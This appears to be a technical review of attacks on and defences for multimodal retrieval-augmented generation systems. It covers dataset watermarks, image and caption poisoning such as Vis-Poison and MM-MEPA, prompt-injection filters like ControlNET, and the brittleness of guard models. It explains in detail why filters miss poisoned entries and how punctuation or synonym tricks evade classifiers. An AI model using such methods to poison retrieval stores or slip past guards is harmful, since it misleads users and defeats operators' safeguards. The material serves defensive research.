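With 30 queries to each system, the acronym design gives t = 0.595 / √(0.22/30) ≈ 6.9, and the spatial design gives t = 0.35 / √(0.45/30) ≈ 2.9. A t of about 2 is enough for the usual 5% significance level, which fits the researchers' finding that both designs reached it within 30 queries. To avoid false accusations, they recommend a much stricter level of 3 in 100,000, which requires a t of about 4. The spatial design would need roughly 60 queries to reach that.

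The spatial design is weaker because its answers are easier to guess. A model that has never seen the picture may well say that a monkey is holding a banana. In the experiments, systems without the watermarks gave the expected answer to 4% to 20% of the spatial probes and at most 1% of the acronym probes.

Some of the reported p-values are below 10⁻²⁸⁰, which overstates the evidence because the test treats ten differently worded questions about the same image as independent. Such questions tend to succeed or fail together. But the difference in success rates is so large that this hardly affects the conclusion.

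The test also makes filtering harder because the owner doesn't need every watermark to survive. Based on the values in the table, if a filter deleted 90% of the acronym watermarks, the success rate would fall from 0.60 to about 0.065, still above 0.005. Assuming the answers are independent, the owner could reach a t of 4 with about 360 queries, fewer than the 500 in the experiment.

### What the VLM filters caught

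Chen and colleagues tested filters that ask a VLM to inspect the images. In the main test, they drew 5,000 images from MultimodalQA, added ten watermark images and showed the full set to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL in groups of five. For the acronym design, they told the model that any picture with an unusual acronym was a watermark. For the spatial design, they told it that watermarks look unnatural or defy common sense. They later tried two stricter filters that judge one image at a time, running each three times.

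| What the model had to flag | Images at a time | Design | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual acronyms | 5 | Acronym | 0% | 2.84% |
| Unnatural images | 5 | Spatial | 0% | 2.36% |
| Any text | 1 | Acronym | 100% | 61% to 72% |
| Unreasonable or unnatural images | 1 | Spatial | 2% to 4% | 2.8% to 4.1% |

In the main test, the model flagged about 142 normal images per run while looking for acronyms and about 118 while looking for odd scenes, and it found no watermarks. The results are averages over five runs, so the model had 50 chances to catch a watermark of each kind. If those chances were independent, a filter with a TPR of up to 6% could plausibly miss all 50. A filter that flagged images at random at the same FPR would miss all 50 about a quarter of the time. The test shows that the filter is very weak, but not that it is worse than guessing.

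The model's reading ability is unlikely to be the problem. A smaller model from the same family, with 7 billion parameters, gave the right full name 99.6% of the time when given an acronym watermark from MultimodalQA. The larger model probably also read the words but did not flag them as unusual, which is understandable because most images in the collection contain some text. Showing it five images at a time may also have made detection less reliable. The test that flagged any text changed both the instruction and the number of images, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the jump from 0% to 100%.

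Flagging every image that contains text reliably finds acronym watermarks, but in MultimodalQA it would also remove between 3,072 and 3,601 of 5,000 normal images. Most of these images probably do contain text, which is all the model was asked to detect. The FPR therefore depends mainly on how many normal images in the store contain text. In a collection of 100,000 bird photographs, of which 0.5% show a sign or a label, the same rule would flag about 500 normal images, which one person could check in a day. An operator could also blur the text and keep the rest of the picture. Chen and colleagues conclude that the rule is impractical because it would ruin the stolen collection, which is true of MultimodalQA but not of every store.

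A data owner with a collection of text-free photographs would have good reason to use the spatial design instead, and none of the filters tested worked against it. Asking whether each image looked unnatural caught 2% to 4% of the spatial watermarks and flagged 2.8% to 4.1% of the normal images, so the answers were essentially useless for telling them apart. With ten watermarks among 5,000 images, this filter would flag between 138 and 205 normal images per run and usually no watermarks.

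Checking for signs of artificial generation might work better in a store that should contain only real photographs, because the watermarks in the spatial design come from an image generator. Chen and colleagues did not test such a detector. It would be less useful in a store that already contains many generated illustrations.

They also report that Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-VL never refused to answer questions about the spatial watermarks. This doesn't test a filter, because the models had to answer a question about the image, not decide whether it belonged in the collection. A model can recognise that a scene is absurd and still name the fruit on the dog's head. A refusal would mainly reflect the model's safety training.

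In another test, the researchers trained a VLM to refuse questions about watermarks, using 100 examples of refusals and 800 ordinary examples to preserve its other abilities. When the retriever supplied a watermark, the share of expected answers fell from 99.6% to 87.2% for acronyms and from 98.4% to 89.3% for scenes, so the owner could still detect both easily. Accuracy on 2,000 ordinary questions fell from 27.25% to 24.90%. Chen and colleagues call this a significant loss of 8.62%, but that figure is relative. The absolute drop is 2.35 percentage points, or 47 questions, which is a weaker argument against the defence than its failure to prevent detection.

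### Why several earlier filters have little to work with

AQUA puts its signal in the visible content of the image, so much of what other filters measure is absent. Chen and colleagues rotated, compressed and otherwise distorted the watermarks, and also had generative models redraw them. The acronym watermarks kept an average rank of 1.07 or better, and the VLM gave the expected answer at least 96% of the time when it received them. The corresponding figures for the spatial watermarks were 1.61 and 87%. Because these results changed so little, feature squeezing, which compares a model's output before and after an image loses fine detail, would probably find almost nothing.

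For comparison, the researchers also built a watermark from a faint, optimised pixel pattern. It needed more than 200 queries to reach the 5% significance level, and when the VLMs received the image, they gave the expected answer only 19% to 31% of the time. Feature squeezing might expose hidden patterns like this, but they are much less effective than visible content in this setting.

Checking the images with a second encoder is unlikely to help either. The noise images from *MM-PoisonRAG* depended on the particular encoder, but AQUA's images worked almost as well with SigLIP as with CLIP, a related model. With SigLIP, the average rank was 1.11 for acronyms and 1.39 for scenes.

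Counting how often each image is retrieved is a promising way to find an image that ranks first for almost every query. Ordinary queries never retrieve a watermark, but they never retrieve most normal images in a large store either. If an operator ran 10,000 queries on WebQA and retrieved five images for each, the results could include at most 50,000 different images. At least 87% of the collection would never appear, so the operator could not reasonably delete every unretrieved image.

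### Five points in a plot

Chen and colleagues also argue that AQUA would be hard to find from embeddings. They used principal component analysis to plot the embeddings of five watermarks and their probe queries in two dimensions, along with those of 300 normal images and normal queries. The watermarks appear among the normal images, and the researchers conclude that AQUA is very stealthy. They did not calculate any outlier score.

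The plot can't support that conclusion. As with the plot of poisoned passages by Kim and colleagues, groups that overlap in two dimensions may be separate in the full space, which here has 768. Five watermarks also have very little influence on which two directions the plot keeps. Suppose normal images have a variance of σ² in some direction, and all five watermarks lie ten standard deviations from the normal mean in that direction. A filter that checked this direction would find them immediately. But they make up only 1.6% of the 305 images, so the total variance in that direction is

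0.984 σ² + 0.016 × 0.984 × (10σ)² ≈ 2.6 σ²

The plot would leave out this direction if any two others had a larger variance. That is likely, because the variance of embeddings differs greatly between directions. If the researchers projected images and queries together, the modality gap probably took up one of the two axes, leaving only one for all the differences between images.

The small sample is also a problem, because even if a real outlier filter had missed all five watermarks, its true positive rate could plausibly be as high as 45%.

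The retrieval results can't settle the matter either. It might seem that an image must be unusual to beat 58,075 others for its probe query, but the geometry doesn't require this. Let u be the embedding of the probe query, w that of the watermark and v that of any other image, all of length one. If the watermark's similarity to the query is higher by a margin of δ, then

u · (w − v) = δ

Because u has length one, the distance between w and v must be at least δ. With a margin of 0.05, the watermark only has to be 0.05 away from its nearest neighbour, and two vectors that far apart have a cosine similarity of 0.999. An image can therefore rank first for its own probe query and still be almost indistinguishable from an ordinary image to an outlier filter. Finding out whether AQUA's images are that close to ordinary ones requires measuring them.

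Whether an outlier filter can find a watermarked image may depend on the other images in the store. The VLM found text in about two thirds of the MultimodalQA images, so a shop sign with an invented name has many similar neighbours there. In a store of text-free photographs, the same image might be isolated, and an outlier filter could find it without a VLM reading the text. The spatial watermarks combine objects that rarely occur together, so they may lie in sparse regions of either store.

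To make the statistical test cleaner, Chen and colleagues suggest planting ten watermarks for a single probe query when the retriever returns five images, so that all five results are watermarks. If ten pictures of the same invented name were close together in the embedding space, a local density test could miss them because each would have close neighbors, though a cluster filter might find them as a group.

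The missing experiment would take little computing time. Huang and colleagues scored 2.3 million image-caption pairs for local density in 15 minutes. At that rate, scoring all of MultimodalQA would take less than half a minute once the embeddings were ready.

### Outlier scores for watermarks in text

Researchers have more evidence about watermarks in text, though much of it concerns removing them rather than finding them. *Ward* (Jovanović, Staab and colleagues, 2024) has a language model rewrite all the documents the owner wants to protect, slightly favouring words from a secret list, and then looks for an excess of those words in the suspect system's answers. An automated judge rated the quality of 100 rewritten documents at 0.898, compared with 0.903 for the originals. Jovanović and colleagues infer that the documents would be hard to identify, but they did not test a filter. *Dataset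 Protection via Watermarked Canaries in Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) instead adds a small number of synthetic documents with a similar statistical mark. In tests reported in *SentinelRAG* (Kwok, Yang and colleagues, 2026), paraphrasing the text largely erased both signals, so an unauthorised user may not need to find the marked documents at all. The watermark in *RAG-WM* (Lv, Sun and colleagues, 2025) survives paraphrasing because it plants made-up relationships between real things, attached to genuine passages. Lv and colleagues tried to find 200 planted texts among 2,000 clean ones by perplexity, and report a detection rate of 13.05%. This is the average of three F1 scores, the highest of which was 16.4%, slightly below the 16.7% that a filter would score by flagging every text. Removing exact duplicates also failed, because the planted texts all differ.

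Kwok and colleagues tested whether filters can detect their own watermark, SentinelRAG, a measurement that is missing for AQUA. SentinelRAG is the nearest text equivalent to an invented acronym. A language model writes passages about things that don't exist, such as a drug called Xylophine-9, in the style of the surrounding collection, and the owner later asks what the drug is for. The researchers tested three outlier detectors on the passages' embeddings, as well as a perplexity filter. The table gives the AUROC, then the TPR at an FPR of 5%, for two specialised collections (NFCorpus on medicine and FiQA on finance) and two general ones.

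| Collection | Isolation forest | Local outlier factor | Distance from k-means centres | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFCorpus | 0.344 (0%) | 0.496 (6%) | 0.574 (4%) | 0.612 (7%) |
| FiQA | 0.625 (11%) | 0.654 (10%) | 0.736 (14%) | 0.682 (7%) |
| MS MARCO | 0.504 (2%) | 0.661 (8%) | 0.613 (4%) | 0.589 (5%) |
| HotpotQA | 0.563 (0%) | 0.693 (2%) | 0.691 (0%) | 0.714 (10%) |

None of these filters would be much use. On MS MARCO, which has 8.8 million passages, the local outlier factor would flag about 440,000 clean passages to catch four of 50 watermarks. Still, the watermarks are statistically distinguishable from real passages, contrary to what Kwok and colleagues claim. On HotpotQA, a planted passage was further from the k-means centres than a random clean passage 69% of the time. The k-means filter still caught none of the planted passages at a false-positive rate of 5%, because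 the most extreme passages were all genuine.

A filter's results depend heavily on what it measures and on the collection. Another filter in the same study removes any passage that is too far from all the passages that ordinary queries retrieve. At one setting, it removed 47 of the 50 watermarks and 36.7% of the clean passages from FiQA. At the same setting on MS MARCO, it removed only one watermark and 3.7% of the clean passages. Kwok and colleagues attribute the difference to FiQA's small size and narrow subject.

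They count the FiQA result as a failure for the filter, since an unauthorised user would lose more than a third of the collection. A security team protecting its own store might not, because someone could read the flagged passages instead of deleting them. FiQA has 2,944 passages in their experiment, so the filter would flag about 1,080 clean ones, and about one flagged passage in 24 would be planted.

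## Poison confined to the image or to its metadata

The targeted entries in *MM-PoisonRAG* contain the same false claim in both the picture and the caption. Two attacks from 2026 poison only the image or only its text. Vis-Poison, by Liang and colleagues, edits a photograph and leaves all text unchanged. MM-MEPA, which Edemacu and Shokri (2026) present in *Hidden in the Metadata*, changes only an image's metadata, meaning its caption, tags or other descriptive text. A filter that examines only the unaltered part of such an entry cannot detect the poison.

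### A detail that the caption leaves out

One question in Vis-Poison is what Rembrandt is holding in his self-portrait as Saint Paul. The correct answer is a book, but in the edited picture he is holding a sword, and the rest of the painting looks the same.

In a system that searches by caption, the captioning prompt asks for a concise summary to help retrieval, so the caption will probably name the painter and the subject and may not mention his hands. That caption is true and matches the question well, but when the VLM receives the picture, the question directs it to the hands. Liang and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a rooster. When they asked a small VLM for a caption, its attention spread over the whole scene, but when they asked how many toes a rooster has, it concentrated on the feet.

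Some systems skip the caption and compare the question directly with the image's embedding, a method called shared-embedding retrieval. A small edit changes this embedding little because most of the picture stays the same. Liang and colleagues compared 180 pairs of original and edited images and found that 98.9% of the edited images' embeddings were within a cosine distance of 0.2 from the original (cosine distance is 1 minus cosine similarity). In caption-based retrieval, 88.3% of the pairs had captions within that distance of each other. Some of the larger caption distances may arise because a model can describe the same picture in several ways.

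A cosine distance of 0.2 is an angle of about 37°, which isn't negligible. The study doesn't report how far apart unrelated images are, and it didn't test an outlier filter on the embeddings. But the closer an edited image is to its original, the more often such a filter will treat the two alike.

### How often the attack works

The main test used 1,260 questions from WebQA, spread evenly over nine types of edit. Two VLMs could answer half the questions without retrieval and failed on the other half. The researchers added the edited images to stores of up to 30,000 everyday photographs from COCO or Flickr30k, and the system retrieved one image per question. The attacker had no access to the retriever, the captioning model or the VLM that answered. An earlier image-only attack, *One Pic is All it Takes* (2025), targeted screenshots of document pages. According to Liang and colleagues, it mainly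 relied on access to the models or on text written into the page.

With 30,000 entries, the edited image ranked first for 57.2% to 88.0% of the questions, depending on the store and the retrieval method. When the six VLMs received the image, they gave the attacker's answer 68.1% to 73.1% of the time. The end-to-end attack success rate was between 40.16% and 65.40%. Colour changes were the most effective, misleading the VLMs in 86.9% of cases, compared with 53.9% for layout changes.

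The retrieval rates are probably higher than they would be if the store also contained the original picture. The edited Rembrandt only had to outrank photographs of things like kitchens and skateboarders. The genuine painting would have had a similar score and would often have come first.

After receiving the edited image, the VLMs also gave the attacker's answer to 62.4% of the questions they had answered correctly without retrieval. The prompt's instruction to base the answer on the retrieved image contributed to this. Operators have good reason to include such an instruction, though, because clean images raised average accuracy from 49.3% to 83.6%.

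### Looking for signs of editing

Liang and colleagues tested two kinds of filter on 180 of the edited images. The image filter was the forgery detector from *TruFor* (Guillaro, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2022). A camera's lens, sensor and compression software leave a faint pattern across the whole photograph. *TruFor* trained a network to extract this pattern, using 24,757 unaltered photographs from 1,475 camera models. The network learned to give similar outputs for patches that share a camera, position and editing history, and different outputs for other patches. If someone pastes in an object from another photograph, the pattern usually breaks at the object's edge.

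TruFor combines this pattern with the visible content to map suspicious regions. It also estimates how reliable each part of the map is, which reduces false alarms, and turns the result into a score for the whole image. On seven older test sets with a threshold of 0.5, its balanced accuracy (the average of the share of manipulated images it flags and the share of clean images it accepts) was 78.1%.

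The edited images from Vis-Poison had an average score of 0.11, and TruFor blocked only 7 of 180 (3.89%). Liang and colleagues give no false positive rate, because they screened only poisoned images. If TruFor wrongly flagged 5% of clean photographs, it would flag about nine out of 180, so blocking seven poisoned images could be no better than chance. Even with no false alarms, its balanced accuracy would be only 52%. Running it on the 180 originals would have shown whether it did better than chance. *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026) uses this design, testing whether a detector flags an edited photograph and also accepts the original.

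TruFor probably failed because the editing model redraws the entire image. Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues (2026), in *TGIF2*, compared AI edits pasted back into the original photograph with edits saved as a complete new picture, in which even the apparently unchanged areas differ slightly. TruFor located the changed pixels with an F1 score of 0.75 in the pasted versions and 0.14 in the fully redrawn ones. A redrawn picture has the generator's traces everywhere, so there is no break in the pattern to find. Vis-Poison's editor, FLUX.2 klein, produces a new picture from a photograph and an instruction, and Liang and colleagues describe no step that pastes the change back into the original.

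TruFor may also have failed on Vis-Poison because the edits look natural. Zhuang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Find the Edit When Nothing Looks Wrong?*, had AI editors replace the same object in a photograph twice, once with something ordinary and once with something odd, such as a cat with an extra head. They ran nine detectors on three collections of photographs, and in 26 of the 27 combinations the detectors located the ordinary replacements less accurately. But the difference was tiny for TruFor on edits made by a related FLUX.2 editor. In COCO photographs, the overlap between the region TruFor marked and the reference region, as a share of their combined area, was 0.052 for ordinary replacements and 0.057 for odd ones. TruFor could hardly locate either kind, so the natural look of the edits probably explains little of its failure on Vis-Poison.

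Retraining can help if the defender knows which editor the attacker uses. Mareen and colleagues retrained another detector, MMFusion, on redrawn images from several editors, which raised its F1 score on such images from 0.13 to 0.74. But when they trained detectors only on edits by the FLUX.1 models, the F1 scores on images from two older editors were 0.20 or lower.

An operator could instead use a detector designed for AI-generated images. Such a detector doesn't need a break between real and altered regions. *DailyBench* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested these detectors on photographs that six AI models, including FLUX.2 klein, had partly altered. Detectors with a balanced accuracy of 91% to 96% on an older benchmark scored 43% to 67% on these photographs, where guessing would give 50%.

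Better detectors would still flag harmless edits. A museum may sharpen a scan with AI, and a shop may replace the background of a product photograph. Mareen and colleagues note that genuine photographs can trigger these detectors after AI enhancement, even if their content hasn't changed. In a database with many such pictures, a detector could identify every edit correctly, yet most of the images it flagged could be harmless.

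### Screening the caption

In the text filter, GPT-5.4 first captioned the edited image. One model then checked the caption for attempts to manipulate an AI system, and another searched the web to see whether the caption's claims were true. Together, these checks blocked 41 of 180 captions (22.78%). Liang and colleagues again report no false positive rate. The rate may not be negligible, because captioning models sometimes misdescribe ordinary photographs, and a fact-checker could correctly reject those captions.

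The filter had little to check when the caption omitted the altered detail. The fact-checker also had instructions to accept any claim unless it found clear evidence against it, so a caption that mentioned the detail could still pass if the web had nothing on the subject. One Vis-Poison image changes the downspouts on a pub in Chester from red to black, and few websites are likely to describe their colour. An AQUA watermark would probably pass for the same reason, since no source contradicts an acronym its owner has just invented.

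The same screen did much better when the attack was in the text. In *PoisonedEye*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) planted a single image-text pair to control the answer to a target question, and extended the attack to whole classes of questions. The screen blocked every PoisonedEye sample in the comparison by Liang and colleagues, who attribute this to the instructions in the attack's text. Ordinary captions don't give a model instructions, so a filter needs no knowledge of the subject to detect them.

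The screen also frequently blocked the poisoned texts from *PoisonedRAG* and *MM-PoisonRAG*, which state the false claim openly. Perplexity and feature squeezing, by contrast, had flagged only about a tenth of *MM-PoisonRAG*'s basic targeted entries. A fact-checker can look up the claim even when the text is fluent.

### Retrieving more images

Liang and colleagues also tested whether additional images would weaken the attack. They selected another 180 cases in which the edited image ranked first in a COCO store of 30,000 images. When the VLMs received only this image, they gave the attacker's answer 70.6% of the time on average. When they also received the next two images, the rate fell to 63.1%. The decline ranged from 3.3 percentage points for Qwen3.5 to 11.1 for Llama 4 Maverick.

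The two extra images were probably everyday photographs of other subjects. They could distract the model from the edited picture but would rarely contradict it, so the test doesn't show how much a second photograph of the same subject would help.

Retrieving more images also gives the poison more chances to reach the model. The retriever in this test ranked the edited image first for 84.05% of the questions in the main experiment. At a success rate of 70.6%, that would mislead the model on about 59% of all questions. If the system retrieved three images and the edited one was among them for 94% of the questions, the lower success rate of 63.1% would produce the same total. The end-to-end benefit is therefore smaller than the 7.4-point drop the researchers report, and could disappear.

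### False metadata on a genuine image

MM-MEPA threatens data stores, such as those of news archives and online shops, whose operators control the images but let many people edit the text. In one example, a user asks what style of earrings P. Susheela is wearing in a photograph. The photograph is genuine, but a planted caption says the earrings are studs, and the system repeats this.

Edemacu and Shokri assume that the system ranks each entry by a weighted average of two similarities:

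score = α · sim(question, image) + (1 − α) · sim(question, text)

The attacker can't change the first term but can raise the second with a caption close to the question. To pass a consistency check, the attacker also rejects any caption that doesn't match the image well enough.

The researchers planted one false caption per question for 230 questions from MultimodalQA and 2,511 from WebQA. The system retrieved one entry per question for MultimodalQA and two for WebQA. Across four retrievers and two VLMs, the attack success rate ranged from 24.2% to 91.6%. The researchers then tested a defence that rewords the question before retrieval, in case the false captions depended on the question's exact wording. The table shows the results for LLaVA, the more accurate of the two VLMs.

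| Questions and retriever | False caption retrieved | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy under attack | ASR | ASR with reworded questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultimodalQA, CLIP | 40.4% | 59.6% | 41.3% | 40.1% | 37.6% |
| MultimodalQA, FLAVA | 38.3% | 47.8% | 34.3% | 36.6% | 36.1% |
| MultimodalQA, OpenCLIP | 43.5% | 59.1% | 38.7% | 40.1% | 38.6% |
| MultimodalQA, SigLIP | 86.5% | 37.8% | 11.3% | 73.3% | 70.8% |
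| WebQA, CLIP | 89.1% | 38.3% | 7.9% | 52.4% | 49.9% |
| WebQA, FLAVA | 89.1% | 39.1% | 7.9% | 51.6% | 50.0% |
| WebQA, OpenCLIP | 94.1% | 39.4% | 6.3% | 54.7% | 51.5% |
| WebQA, SigLIP | 11.4% | 34.0% | 29.5% | 24.2% | 22.8% |

The highest success rate was 91.6%, with SigLIP as the retriever and BLIP-2, the other VLM, on MultimodalQA. Before the attack, SigLIP had found the right entry for only 15.2% of those questions, so the false captions seldom had to displace a correct entry. The highest rate with any of the other three retrievers was 66.7%.

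The success rates also overstate the attack's effect because they include any answer that appears in the false caption, even if the system never retrieved that caption. On WebQA with SigLIP, the system retrieved the false caption for 11.4% of the questions, but the reported success rate is 24.2%. The loss of accuracy is a better measure, and on WebQA it was severe with every retriever except SigLIP.

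Rewording the questions lowered the attack's success rate by at most 4.5 percentage points in any combination of retriever and VLM, and in one case the rate rose slightly. The reworded question has the same meaning, so its embedding stays close to those of the original question and the false caption. This defence can work only against attacks that depend on particular words.

The other defence was the image-caption consistency check. Edemacu and Shokri plotted each image's similarity to its clean caption and to the false caption. The two distributions overlapped heavily with all four retrievers. The paper gives no detection rate or false positive rate, but this plot is better evidence than the two-dimensional plots of embeddings in other studies, because it shows the only quantity the check uses. The overlap is unsurprising, since the attacker had already rejected captions with a low similarity.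 A caption that names the wrong earrings still correctly describes a photograph of a woman wearing earrings, and that may be enough for a high score.

The attack often succeeded even when the system retrieved the genuine entry alongside the false caption. On WebQA with CLIP, the system retrieved a correct image for 52.8% of the questions and the false caption for 89.1%, so it must have retrieved both for at least 41.9%. LLaVA still answered only 7.9% of all questions correctly. However, LLaVA and BLIP-2 are old models, and a current VLM might rely more on the photograph itself.

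Edemacu and Shokri suggest that future work compare the results of several retrievers and treat disagreement as a warning. This seems unpromising given their figures. On WebQA, CLIP and FLAVA each missed the false caption for 10.9% of the questions, and OpenCLIP missed it for 5.9%. All three therefore returned the false caption for at least 72% of the questions, even if no two of them missed it on the same question. SigLIP usually disagreed with them, but it also seldom found the correct entry.

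They also suggest checking whether the caption fits particular regions of the image. This check is more promising for the earrings, because the photograph contains the evidence against the caption.

### Checking the specific claim

The filters in both studies evaluate a whole image or a whole caption, although only one detail is false. Once a question arrives, the system can identify the relevant detail. It could have a VLM answer the question from the image alone, then compare the answer with the caption. If the answer is hoop earrings and the caption mentions studs, one of them must be wrong. Neither study tested this check. It would work against MM-MEPA only when the answer is visible, and many captions contain names and dates that can't be determined from the image.

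The comparison wouldn't expose Vis-Poison. The edited painting shows a sword, and a caption generated from it wouldn't contradict the picture, whether it mentions the sword or omits it. The system would have to check the answer's claim that Rembrandt holds a sword in this self-portrait against a source that doesn't derive from the same file, such as a museum's catalogue entry or another photograph of the painting. Copies of the edited image on several websites would not count as independent evidence.

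As with text, the model's own knowledge is a poor check on what it retrieves. In tests by Liang and colleagues, the VLMs answered at least 34% of the questions wrongly without the clean image and correctly with it. A filter that rejected every image that changed the model's answer would reject the clean image in all those cases.

An external source avoids this problem only if it covers the detail in question. If it doesn't, the operator must either accept the claim, as the fact-checker in Vis-Poison did, or withhold an answer that may well be correct. For example, a photograph may be the only record of the downspouts on the pub in Chester, in which case the operator can judge the photograph only by where it came from.

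## Filters on the query: harmful requests and hidden triggers

A query filter may have to recognise a request that is harmful in itself, such as a request for help with a crime, or an innocent-looking query containing a trigger that makes the system retrieve a planted entry. A classifier can learn from the wording of harmful requests, which usually shows what the user wants. A triggered query, however, may be identical to one an honest user would ask, and is dangerous only because of the planted entry.

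### Comparing a query with labelled examples

Many services screen requests with a classifier that has learned from examples of safe and unsafe text. When people find a new kind of misuse, the developers have to collect examples and retrain the classifier, which typically takes days to weeks. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Class-RAG*, let the classifier look up examples in a library instead, so that an update takes minutes to hours. Here retrieval serves to judge the query, not to answer it:

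1. An encoder turns the incoming prompt into an embedding.
2. The system searches a library of prompts, each with a label and a short explanation of the label, and retrieves the two nearest safe examples and the two nearest unsafe ones.
3. A fine-tuned version of the language model Llama-3-8B reads the new prompt together with the four examples.
4. The model outputs a single token, and the probability it gives to "unsafe" is the score.

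The tests used prompts for image generators, not questions for a RAG system. The measure was the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which averages a filter's precision over all levels of recall. A perfect filter scores 1, and random guessing scores about the share of unsafe prompts in the test. Class-RAG scored 1.000 on CoPro, the dataset that also supplied the training examples. The same language model fine-tuned without retrieval also scored 1.000, so this test can't show whether the library helps.

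A less familiar dataset, I2P++, combines unsafe prompts with about 25,000 captions of ordinary photographs from COCO. Unsafe prompts make up roughly 16% of it, so guessing would score about 0.16. The model without retrieval scored 0.165 and Class-RAG scored 0.229, so neither had learned much that applied to this dataset. Chen and colleagues then added 1,691 labelled examples to the library, taken from parts of I2P++ and a second dataset that they had kept out of the test. This raised Class-RAG's score to 0.791 without retraining.

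This is a strong result for an operator who has just discovered a new kind of misuse and wants to block more of it. It is weaker evidence about misuse nobody has seen yet, because the new examples came from the same collections as the test prompts. All the safe prompts in I2P++ are photo captions, so the examples may also have helped the model tell captions from other prompts.

Unsuitable examples can make the filter worse. With only the original library, Class-RAG's average score on plain and disguised versions of I2P++ was 0.235, while the model scored 0.303 with no examples. With the enlarged library, Class-RAG scored 0.677.

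The disguises were eight automatic changes to the text, such as typing errors, split words and look-alike characters. On CoPro, they had a moderate effect, and the average score was 0.938 with retrieval and 0.908 without. On I2P++, inserting extra punctuation reduced the score with the enlarged library from 0.791 to 0.318. None of the eight is a paraphrase, and a program applied them without checking whether they fooled the filter, so a determined attacker could probably do better.

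An attacker could also poison the library. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues reversed every label in the library and removed the explanations. Class-RAG then rejected 99.5% of the safe prompts but accepted only 12.3% of the unsafe ones, a difference they attribute to the language model's earlier safety training. An attacker who controlled the labels could block almost all normal use, but would have more trouble getting harmful requests through. A real attacker would more likely add a few entries than relabel all of them. Because the system always retrieves two unsafe examples, false "safe" entries could not displace those examples.

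Others have since used the same approach for content moderation. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Google Ads Content Moderation with RAG*, describe a system that can start enforcing rules against a new type of violation within days. The system in *Classification is a RAG problem* (2025) retrieves passages from a written policy on hate speech, so the model judges whether a text breaks that policy instead of whether it is hateful in general.

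### A firewall that reads activations

Yao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *ControlNET*, designed a filter specifically for RAG systems. It examines the activations of the language model that will answer the query:

1. The operator collects ordinary queries from each type of user. These are the anchors.
2. The language model processes each anchor, and the filter records the activations at one layer.
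3. When a new query arrives, the filter adds up the squared distances between its activations and those of the anchors.
4. If the total is too high, the filter treats the query as an attack.
5. A small extra network can then push the model's activations back towards the normal range before the model answers.

Let x be the activation vector of the new query, a₁ to aₙ those of the anchors, and μ the mean of the anchors. The total in step 3 can be rewritten as

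Σⱼ ‖x − aⱼ‖² = n‖x − μ‖² + Σⱼ ‖aⱼ − μ‖²

The last term is the same for every query. For example, if the activations were single numbers and the anchors were 1, 2 and 3, a query at 10 would score 81 + 64 + 49 = 194, which equals 3 × 8² + 2. So ControlNET's score ranks queries by their plain distance from the centre of the ordinary ones. It is an outlier filter, but unlike the Mahalanobis distance used to detect poisoned passages, it ignores which directions ordinary queries vary little in.

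A decision tree, a classifier that learns a series of cut-offs, uses the score to classify the query. Decision trees normally learn from labelled examples, so the operator probably needs sample attacks as well as ordinary queries.

Yao and colleagues tested the filter with three language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The ordinary queries came from MS MARCO, HotpotQA, the financial question set FinQA, and a new dataset from hospitals.

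| Attack | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Getting the system to disclose its instructions | 0.950–0.985 |
| Extracting private data from the store | 0.984–0.996 |
| Reading documents meant for another role | 0.909–0.915 |
| Planting misinformation in the store | 0.915–0.997 |
| Planting text that diverts the conversation | 0.967–0.999 |

In the two planting attacks, the user's question is harmless. The filter can detect these attacks because it processes the question, the system's instructions and the retrieved passages together, so these results concern retrieved text more than queries. With all three models, detection of planted misinformation was best on FinQA and worst on MS MARCO. This is probably because financial questions and documents resemble one another, so fake news stands out among them, whereas MS MARCO's web passages cover almost any topic.

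The results for queries are impressive, but the test was probably easy because attacks that tell a model to ignore its instructions read very differently from questions about company accounts or Wikipedia articles. As with the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues audited, false alarms might be more common if the normal queries included harmless ones that look suspicious, such as a user asking how the system works.

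Requests for another role's documents are harder to filter, because the same question may be legitimate from an accountant and improper from a doctor. The filter's accuracy was only 67% to 72%, which Yao and colleagues attribute to the roles dealing with similar subjects. An AUROC of 0.91 would normally allow higher accuracy on a balanced test, so the cut-off may also have been badly placed. If a hospital knows each user's role, it is more reliable to search only the documents that role may read.

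The filter seems to respond more to vocabulary than to intent. The model's first layers, which are closest to the raw words, gave the best results. For attempts to obtain the system's instructions, the AUROC fell from 0.99 at the first layer to 0.94 at the last. The study tested only one evasion, which replaced five words of the attack with synonyms. This hardly affected detection of most kinds of attack, but it lowered the AUROC for data extraction by more than 0.1. An attacker who could run the same model and choose synonyms by their effect on the score would presumably evade the filter more often.

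ControlNET also did better than three existing defences against prompt injection, the smuggling of instructions into a model's input. The best of them, known-answer detection, had an AUROC between 0.872 and 0.897. The other two scored below 0.35, but they add reminders to the prompt and aren't designed to detect anything, so comparing them with ControlNET is not very informative. The correction in step 5 reduced the similarity between the model's ordinary answers and the reference answers by at most 0.02, where 1 means identical. This test did not measure how many attacks the correction stops.

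### Guard models and retrieved text

Operators often use a guard model, a language model used only to label a request or an answer as safe or unsafe. Developers usually test guards on requests alone. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tests how guards behave when they also receive the documents that the system has retrieved for the request.

One study used 6,795 harmful queries from seven benchmarks and retrieved five documents for each from a collection of 27.9 million Wikipedia extracts. The documents were harmless and the queries stayed the same, so the guards' verdicts should not have changed. But across five guards, the verdict changed for an average of 10.9% of the queries. On average, 72% of each guard's changes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one.

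Llama Guard 4, the newest in its series, was the least stable guard. The documents changed its verdict on 24% of the harmful queries, and 90% of those changes were for the worse. They therefore made it miss about 22% of the harmful queries and helped it catch about 2%, for a net loss of 19 percentage points. The two most stable guards were versions of GPT-oss, a general-purpose model from OpenAI that She and colleagues prompted to act as a guard.

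The documents also changed the verdicts on about 14% of 1,569 harmless queries, chosen because they tend to cause false alarms, but here two thirds of the changes corrected a false alarm. Adding documents was thus similar to raising a filter's threshold, which reduces false alarms but increases misses. She and colleagues suggest that guards associate encyclopedic text with safe content, or that they default to "safe" when the input becomes complicated.

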